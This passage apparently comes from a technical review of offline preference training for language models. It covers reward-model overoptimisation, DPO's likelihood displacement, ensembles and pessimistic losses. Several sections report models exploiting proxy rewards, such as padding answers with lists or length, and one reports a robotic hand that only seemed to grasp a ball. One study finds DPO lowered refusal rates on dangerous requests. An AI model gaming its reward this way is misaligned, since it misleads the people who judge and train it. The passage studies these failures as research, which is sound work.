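Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a fixed log of conversations with people. The situation was the conversation so far, and each word was an action. The researchers computed rewards from the log afterwards, using signs of a good conversation, such as how positive the person's replies were.

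The chatbot chose from about 20,000 words at each step, and for almost every context the log contained only one of them. Q-learning therefore took the maximum over thousands of value estimates that no data could correct.

The training method used two protections. It penalised KL divergence from a language model already trained on ordinary dialogue, which is the same kind of penalty that preference training now uses. It also computed each target value several times with random parts of the network switched off and took a low estimate, which is a form of pessimism.

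In live conversations, these chatbots did better than chatbots trained with earlier offline methods. However, people did not rate their quality higher than the original language model's. The penalty therefore prevented damage, but the experiment does not show that learning from the log improved conversations. The rewards were also rough measures of what people wanted, so extrapolation error may not explain the lack of improvement.

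### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it affordable to measure the problem in detail by using a reward model in place of human judges. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human judgements. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's responses were actually improving.

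The experiments used two optimisation methods. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning with PPO trains the language model on the proxy's scores. In both methods, the proxy scores new responses but stays fixed.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

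$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later decline, and their values differ by method. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

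Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it still predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a given divergence carries a different risk under each method.

### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores four points above the mean then has an expected true quality two points above the mean. With stronger selection on the proxy, expected quality rises only half as much as the score, but it keeps rising.

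Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, such as answers far longer than any in its training data. This is extrapolation error, though they inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. They also used a gold model, and measured how often a proxy agreed with it on pairs of responses that a language model wrote at different stages of training. The proxy became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data.

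The amount of data also matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the proxies were limited by a lack of data rather than a lack of training time.

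Larger proxies also did better when trained on the same 90,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.33 would raise the peak gain from about 1.4 to 2.5. The data were the same, so the damage depends on how a network generalises as well as on which responses the data cover.

Increasing the size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

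### What the gold model leaves out

Researchers can use a gold model to measure how far a proxy departs from its source of labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would give this trick a high score, so the trick would count as a success in the experiment.

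The labels are also unrealistically consistent. The gold model always labeled the higher-scoring response as better, even when the difference was tiny, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds. A proxy would probably need more human comparisons than gold-model comparisons to learn as much.

The gold model is itself a network trained on limited data, so both reward models are extrapolating when the language model moves far from its starting point. If they share a mistake, it will not show up in the gold score, and if only the gold model is wrong, its falling score may exaggerate the damage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that overoptimisation happens and that better reward models delay it, but developers cannot use the point where the gold score peaks to decide how much training is safe when people are the judges.

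### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implied reward can go wrong in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, whose first author had also introduced DPO, tested this with three losses. If m is the preferred response's lead in implied reward over the rejected one, the losses for each pair are:

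| Method | Loss | Effect of a larger lead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | always lowers the loss, but by less and less |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | (m − 1)² | raises the loss once the lead exceeds 1 |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | makes no difference once the lead exceeds 1 |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tested each combination of loss and model size at seven values of the KL coefficient β, for 63 configurations in all. A smaller β gives the model a larger *KL budget*, or more freedom to move away from the reference model. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

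All three methods overoptimised. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With large budgets, the models usually performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, well before they had seen any pair twice. Further training made them worse while the KL divergence kept growing.

The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately and moved furthest from its reference. The largest model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower, which is consistent with its penalty on excessive leads. But SLiC, which gives no reward for increasing the lead beyond 1, behaved much like DPO, so DPO's endless incentive to increase it cannot be the whole explanation.

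Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error was about three percentage points when the model won half the time. A small dip in one run could be noise, but the pattern appeared across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when the team trained a different model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the formula's fit does not show that the two failures have the same cause.

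Length explains part of the problem. The implied reward depended more on response length in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. Correcting for length during training changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so the models must have exploited other features too.

Rafailov and colleagues also built a toy problem with 27 possible sequences and a single preference pair. All three methods moved a large share of the probability to sequences not in the data. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as expected when many different policies can minimise the loss.

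### A falling probability can be harmless

DPO often makes the preferred responses themselves less likely, which looks like a clear sign of failure. However, some decline is expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average change in their log-probability is then

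$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model tends to lower this average. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers half the time each, and training changes the split to 90% and 10%. The average log-probability falls by about 0.51, although the model still gives only good answers.

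In the summary experiments, win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell as the probability of those responses dropped further. Tang and colleagues found that preferred responses from the original data also became less likely in their online runs, though the drop was largest offline. How much harm this does depends on which responses become more likely instead.

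### When training towards "No" produces "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this decline *likelihood displacement*. They studied it in a very simple case, with one prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement and two one-word answers, one of them preferred. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer and then applied DPO. The table gives averages over ten runs, at the point where the preferred answer had lost the most probability.

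| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of Yes |

The largest drop in probability was harmless because the lost probability went to variants of the same answer. But when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, much of the lost probability often went to answers with the opposite meaning.

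This happens because of how a language model represents words. The model assigns a vector W to each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. When DPO changes that state, the score of any token z changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{\text{preferred}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

The subtraction can cancel what the two answers have in common. In an invented example, each word is represented by a vector of two numbers. The first measures how negative the word is, and the second measures some other feature. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and training moves the internal state by 1.5 times that difference.

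| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 30% |
| Never | (2, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +3 | 10% | 70% |

Training achieved its stated aim, because "No" is now about 340 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "Never" is the more negative word, so moving the model away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

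For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$S^+\cdot S^- - \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by this score. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

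The same effect can make a model less safe. The team used DPO to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over the other. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on requests held out from training.

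The models had written these responses themselves, so a mismatch between the data and the starting model cannot explain the failure. More pairs of the same kind would not have solved it either, because training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. When both responses refuse, the pair contains no direct evidence against complying, so the effect of training on compliance depends on how the model represents language.

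### Pairs written by other models

Offline training can cause further harm when the training pairs differ from the model's own responses. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses labeled for safety and helpfulness. The starting model had learned from a different set of instructions, so its answers differed from those in the pairs. The table shows how often separate evaluation models judged the answers safe and how they scored the answers' helpfulness relative to a published model.

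| Training | Safe answers | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.6 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.2 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.6 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly written answers | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is sensitive to the mismatch. Their results support this only partly, because fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly. The four-round version also replaced the dataset's labels with those of a reward model, so the new responses may not account for all of the improvement. This version corrected the safety problem, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

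On difficult programming problems, DPO did poorly even when trained on fresh responses. Xu and colleagues started with a 34-billion-parameter model that solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems when allowed to write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. After DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Repeated DPO on new programs produced a model that solved only 3.2%, while PPO produced one that solved 22.4%.

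Test cases checked these programs, so errors in a learned reward cannot explain the gap, but poor training settings might. A basic version of PPO also did worse than the starting model on a related measure, solving 7.7% of problems within 1,000 attempts compared with the starting model's 12.0%. Larger batches and other adjustments raised PPO's share to 21.4%. Similar tuning might have improved DPO, so the result does not show that DPO must fail on code.

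### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training more directly, using the IPO loss for both. The offline version learned from stored pairs, while the online version learned from its own new responses, which a proxy model judged. The proxy had learned from the same stored pairs, so neither version had extra information from the gold model.

Both versions overoptimised. On four public datasets, online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best results were higher, even though the team tried more settings for the offline version. The team then tested five possible explanations for the gap, mostly with models of 770 million parameters.

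| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Train offline on all the data from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons |
| The stored responses are too poor | Take both responses from a strong, already trained policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline models are worse at recognising good responses | Compare accuracy on stored pairs with the quality of new responses | No useful relationship |
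| The loss is at fault because it pushes down rejected responses | Imitate only the preferred responses | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The models are too small | Use models with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test resembles the experiment in which one simulated robot learned from another's records. If the data had stayed in their original order, offline training would have repeated the online run exactly. The shuffled version contained the same responses and labels, so its worse results could not come from a difference in total coverage. Online training also has the advantage that the pairs at each step resemble what the model currently writes. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses need not be perfectly up to date.

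However, these tests do not rule out coverage as an explanation in every case. When the models were trained only to imitate preferred responses, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger models and the original loss, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks. Coverage may matter more in large models than results from the smallest ones suggest.

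Offline training with IPO failed on responses from a strong policy, even though the theoretical guarantees for pessimism require good coverage of only one good policy. Those guarantees don't apply here because IPO is not the kind of pessimistic method they describe. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A weak model may learn little from a comparison between two excellent answers that it would almost never write, because the comparison provides no direct evidence about its own mistakes.

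The accuracy test also shows that a model can be good at recognising better responses but bad at writing them. Offline models identified the preferred response in 60–70% of stored pairs. Online models did so less than half the time but wrote better responses. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

### Larger models and exact rewards

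Larger models reduced some of these failures, but the trends come mostly from models with 11 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. These trends are weak evidence about how those systems would behave, especially since developers combine several kinds of training.

In the more recent experiments described earlier, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Lanchantin and colleagues still found a large gap between online and offline DPO. Online DPO's win rate was 30 points higher when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, and 22 points higher (60% versus 38%) when the judge was GPT-4o, a newer version.

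They also trained the model on mathematics problems, where a program compared each final answer with the known one. This removes most of the uncertainty about the reward, because the program does not extrapolate from past judgements. On a standard set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 47% before training to 54% with offline DPO. Accuracy reached 59% when the model wrote new solutions every 100 steps, and 58–59% with the fully online methods.

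Offline DPO achieved only a little more than half of the available improvement, even though the reward was almost exact and the stored solutions came from the starting model. This is probably because the model's mistakes changed during training while the stored solutions did not. Fresh solutions provided evidence about the new mistakes, and collecting them every 100 steps was enough.

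## Language-model experiments: whether pessimism and support constraints help

Fresh responses reduced the damage in many of the experiments described so far. Remedies from offline reinforcement learning are instead meant to make better use of a fixed set of judgements. Some change the reward scores, others change the training loss, and a few change only how the trained model picks its answers.

### Cautious scores from several reward models

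A single reward model gives no sign of when it is guessing. If a developer trains several on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, they should agree about familiar answers and may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five, known as *ensembles*, and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

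$$r_{\text{penalised}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

An invented example with λ at 0.5 shows how the three differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

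The mean ranks the second answer above the first, but both cautious rules rank the second answer last. None of the rules detects the error that all five models share.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the main reward models 44 million. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels at random, because human judges disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n sampling, they generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three ensembles (the mean and the two cautious rules) improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. The percentages refer to a reward score with no natural unit,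 so they don't show how many more people would prefer the answers.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the rest without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final model considerably worse. Accounting for uncertainty about the reward therefore made most of the KL penalty unnecessary.

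Four or five reward models were enough, and the gains came on top of those from larger reward models or more comparisons.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The ensembles in that study all started from the same pretrained model, so they may have shared the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models, differing only in random seed, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then trained five reward models from each language model.

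The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore cannot show which reward model will remain accurate once a language model optimises against it.

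The next table gives results for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models and the mean score. An even larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's.

| Reward | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further. As Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from one run to the next, the larger reward model's scores often fell when the language model was trained against a single reward model or an ensemble that shared pretraining. With separately pretrained ensembles, this happened only for the smallest reward models. Judgments by PaLM 2, which had not learned from the same preference data, showed more reward exploitation than the larger reward model's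 scores did.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five behaviors that ensembles did not prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with a separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each reward model had learned to associate these features with quality, and all of them extrapolated in the same direction. Disagreement between reward models measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but it can be small far from the data, where detecting uncertainty matters most.

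The two studies differ on how much caution helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the mean of the reward models' scores usually worked best or close to best, and that using the lowest score generally worked less well, though cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller reward models. A likely reason is that caution helps when reward models make different mistakes, as small models trained on noisy labels tend to do, but not when they make the same mistake, because the cautious score is then as wrong as the mean.

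Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a common scale. Preference data don't fix the absolute level of the scores, so one model might score two answers 5 and 4 while another scores them −1 and 0. The lowest score for both answers would then come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

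### Cheaper ensembles

At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, and an ensemble of five needs about 70. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that uses less memory because the reward models share one network and differ only in a final layer, which may contain a few thousand parameters. The design uses the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes replacing the ensemble with an uncertainty estimate meant to work with any trained reward model.

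Sharing weights across an ensemble saves memory but removes some of the differences that make the ensemble useful. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which reward models with separate low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights added throughout the network) were harder to exploit than models that differed only in the last layer. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging can smooth out individual models' errors, but the merged model doesn't provide a measure of disagreement.

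### A steeper penalty

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) needs no ensemble and changes only one line of DPO. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors over three runs. An *epoch* is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
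|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting in the top row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO does better with longer training or a weak penalty, where DPO collapses. At β = 0.05, χPO also deteriorated by the fourth epoch, so its steeper penalty delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

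Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because its penalty is stricter at any given β. A developer using DPO would try larger values of β and stop early. DPO's best result in the table is less than one point below χPO's. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO. This lower sensitivity is still useful when a developer cannot reliably detect when quality starts to fall.

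### Imitation and agreement between models

DPO can reach its minimum loss while the preferred responses become rare. A simple remedy, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a term that raises the loss when this happens:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

In the earlier three-response example, one policy gave the preferred response only 10% of the time. The new term adds 2.3α to that policy's loss, and would add nothing if the policy always gave the preferred response.

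Barla and colleagues tested this remedy, χPO and their own method, PEPO, on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers that have a reasonable probability under all of them. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with each method at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO with imitation |
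|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on every starting model. PEPO's win rate rose and stayed up when it used at least three models for Llama or two for the 7-billion-parameter models. PEPO also did well with a 34-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these tests. The DPO model with the best loss on held-out pairs did not write the best answers, so choosing a model by that loss did not solve the problem.

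Barla and colleagues found that PEPO's advantage narrowed in a small simulation where the reference model had written the responses, as χPO's guarantee assumes. Part of PEPO's gain may also come simply from combining models, since the plain mean worked well for reward models.

PEPO generates answers more slowly than DPO. Its exact version had the best win rate but was the slowest, because it rejects many of the answers it samples. The token-by-token version was faster. PEPO also produces several models and a rule for combining them instead of one model, so it suits only the last stage of training. In some cases, using too many models made the results worse because each one learned from fewer comparisons.

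### Learning from a reward model's margins

If the data contain only one comparison between two answers, DPO keeps pushing their implied rewards apart without limit. A reward model that has learned from many comparisons might estimate a lead of only 1.1 points, which corresponds to winning 75% of the time. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the language model to match that estimate:

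$$L_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can include responses that nobody has judged. The reward model scores every response once before training, so the method is almost as simple as DPO. But its scores for unjudged responses may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also use several reward models. The language model can match any one of them, and an added penalty favours the one that requires the least change from the reference model.

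The experiments used Reddit summaries, a small PaLM 2 language model, and a reward model that was used both to label the data and to evaluate the results. The 30,000 comparisons were selected so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, which created a misleading link between length and quality. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, all the methods that learned from reward models beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

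Fisch and colleagues knew about the length bias and trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different amounts of it, which a developer might not be able to do. When the data favoured short summaries, the language model often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble made from successive versions of one reward model brought no gain. This approach can therefore correct a known bias, but it offers less protection against a bias that nobody has noticed.

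Without the artificial bias, the benefit was small. On a dataset of helpful conversations, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO did so 64.2% of the time.

### Unreliable labels and unfamiliar prompts

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, prepare a model for other differences between training and use. Their method, a *distributionally robust* version of DPO, minimises the worst loss over a range of possible changes. It gives more weight to groups of examples on which the model does badly, alters the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and assumes that a fraction ρ of the labels could be wrong. If m is the preferred response's lead in implied reward, the last of these changes the loss to

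$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$$

This is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so with ρ at 5% the training stops rewarding a lead beyond about 2.9 points.

With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters and all three changes applied together, TPO identified the preferred response in 85.3% of test pairs, compared with 82.6% for DPO. In the worst group of examples, the figures were 79.9% and 76.4%. Most of both gains came from altering the prompts. However, Tang and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the answers a model writes.

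Jian and Yang also trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six standard benchmarks. The largest model's score for following instructions rose from 75.4 with DPO to between 77.5 and 79.6, depending on ρ. Its other five scores changed by at most 1.4 points.

TPO keeps the response pairs fixed and allows only the groups, prompts and labels to vary. It can therefore help with new users or careless judges, but its worst case excludes responses that are not in the data.

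### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n sampling limits extrapolation without further training, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as the original model does. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.001 and the reward model wrongly ranks it first. The user then receives it 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

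Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 candidates and saw outright declines in quality mainly in reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its starting point. A small n is thus a crude but effective constraint. However, it still requires generating n answers for every prompt, and it makes rare excellent answers as hard to find as rare bad ones.

In 2025 several members of the χPO team proposed a pessimistic selection rule that applies the chi-squared penalty at this stage. The idea is to give each candidate a weight

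$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

and to choose c so that the weights average one. The rule then picks a candidate at random in proportion to its weight. If the overrated answer scores 1, all the others score 0 and β is 0.1, its weight is about 11 and the user receives it about 1.1% of the time, even with 10,000 candidates. More computation no longer makes the reward model's mistake more harmful. The developer still has to choose β without knowing how large the mistakes are.

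*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of caution for models that let users request a balance between qualities such as helpfulness and length. If a user requests an unusual balance, the model writes answers for several similar but more common ones, and a reward model picks the answer that best fits the original request. Answers chosen this way won up to 69% of comparisons against answers chosen from the same number written for the exact request. The reward model must still be accurate for unusual requests, so the method protects against gaps in the language model's training but not in the reward model's.

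### What fresh judgements add

All of these remedies are ways to handle an answer nobody has judged. None of them provides evidence about whether the answer is good, but new judgements do. For the lists, a developer could show judges 400 pairs of answers, each with one answer that has a list and one that doesn't. The measured preference would be within about five percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. Training more reward models on the old comparisons could not settle whether judges prefer lists, because the models would all learn the same association.

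Huang and colleagues accept that fresh feedback can reduce overoptimisation but describe it as costly and often impractical. These studies don't compare pessimistic training with spending the same money on new human judgements, so they don't show which gives more improvement. A rough comparison favours fresh responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fresh responses added 30 points to the win rate even with a fixed reward model. Where developers had already tuned DPO well, χPO and reward distillation added less than two points. These figures come from different models and tests, so they indicate only that the gap may be large.

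Pessimism can also be combined with collecting new judgements. It can keep a model usable between rounds of judgement, and disagreement between reward models could show which answers people should judge next. Gleave and Irving tried using reward ensembles to choose answers this way in 2022 and reported negative results, possibly because all the reward models came from the same pretrained model. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on new judgements. New judgements also repeat any systematic mistake that the judges make.

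### The cost of staying close

The main objection to these methods is that a model kept near its data also keeps the data's faults and cannot improve much. For example, the imitation term trains the model to repeat the preferred answer, which is only the better of two. If both answers give a dangerous dose of a drug, the model is trained to repeat the less dangerous one. PEPO can also suppress good answers, because a low probability from one of its models is enough to make any answer rare. Fisch and colleagues warn that if the set of plausible reward models is too broad, the trained model will be nearly identical to the reference model, since any change will score worse under at least one reward model.

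A cautious ensemble of reward models still lets the language model move far from its reference model if the reward models agree, which explains how Coste and colleagues could use a KL penalty 20 times weaker. Moving further also doesn't necessarily improve the model. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to its reference model than DPO did and won at least as often, so DPO's extra movement brought no benefit on that task.

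That answer is weaker when good responses are rare in the starting model and a program can check them, as in the earlier mathematics example. No form of pessimism fixes bad labels or mediocre examples by itself, so the developer has to remove them, correct them or collect better ones.

### Small models and automated judges

Most of the measured gains come from small models, and automated judges produced nearly all the win rates.

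| Remedy | Largest language model trained | Judge or test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | 1.4 billion parameters | 7-billion-parameter reward model | several reward models |
| Separately pretrained ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | the smallest version of PaLM 2 | larger reward model, PaLM 2 | repeated pretraining |
| χPO | 1 billion | GPT-4o | almost none |
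| Reward distillation | a small version of PaLM 2 | reward model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | training and running reward models |
| PEPO | 34 billion | AlpacaEval 2.0 | slower answers, no single final model |
| TPO | 8 billion | simulated preferences, standard benchmarks | extra computation at each training step |

An automated judge may share the mistakes of the reward model it evaluates, as the two judges in Eisenstein and colleagues' study showed. Larger models may also need these remedies less, because they overoptimised less in several earlier experiments.

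Meta and Google have used related techniques. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes adding an imitation term to DPO and collecting new preference data over several rounds. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 describes reinforcement learning with averaged reward models. Both companies used many other techniques too and did not report how much each contributed, so the reports are evidence that these techniques are practical at scale, but not that they prevented extrapolation errors.

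## Validation: what offline checks and public releases have shown

Every remedy for extrapolation errors has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of reward models, and a developer must also decide when to stop training. Trying a few values of each produces dozens of candidate policies. To pick one, the developer must predict how well each would do in use. In a simulator, researchers can check these predictions by running every candidate.

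### Ranking 96 treatment policies

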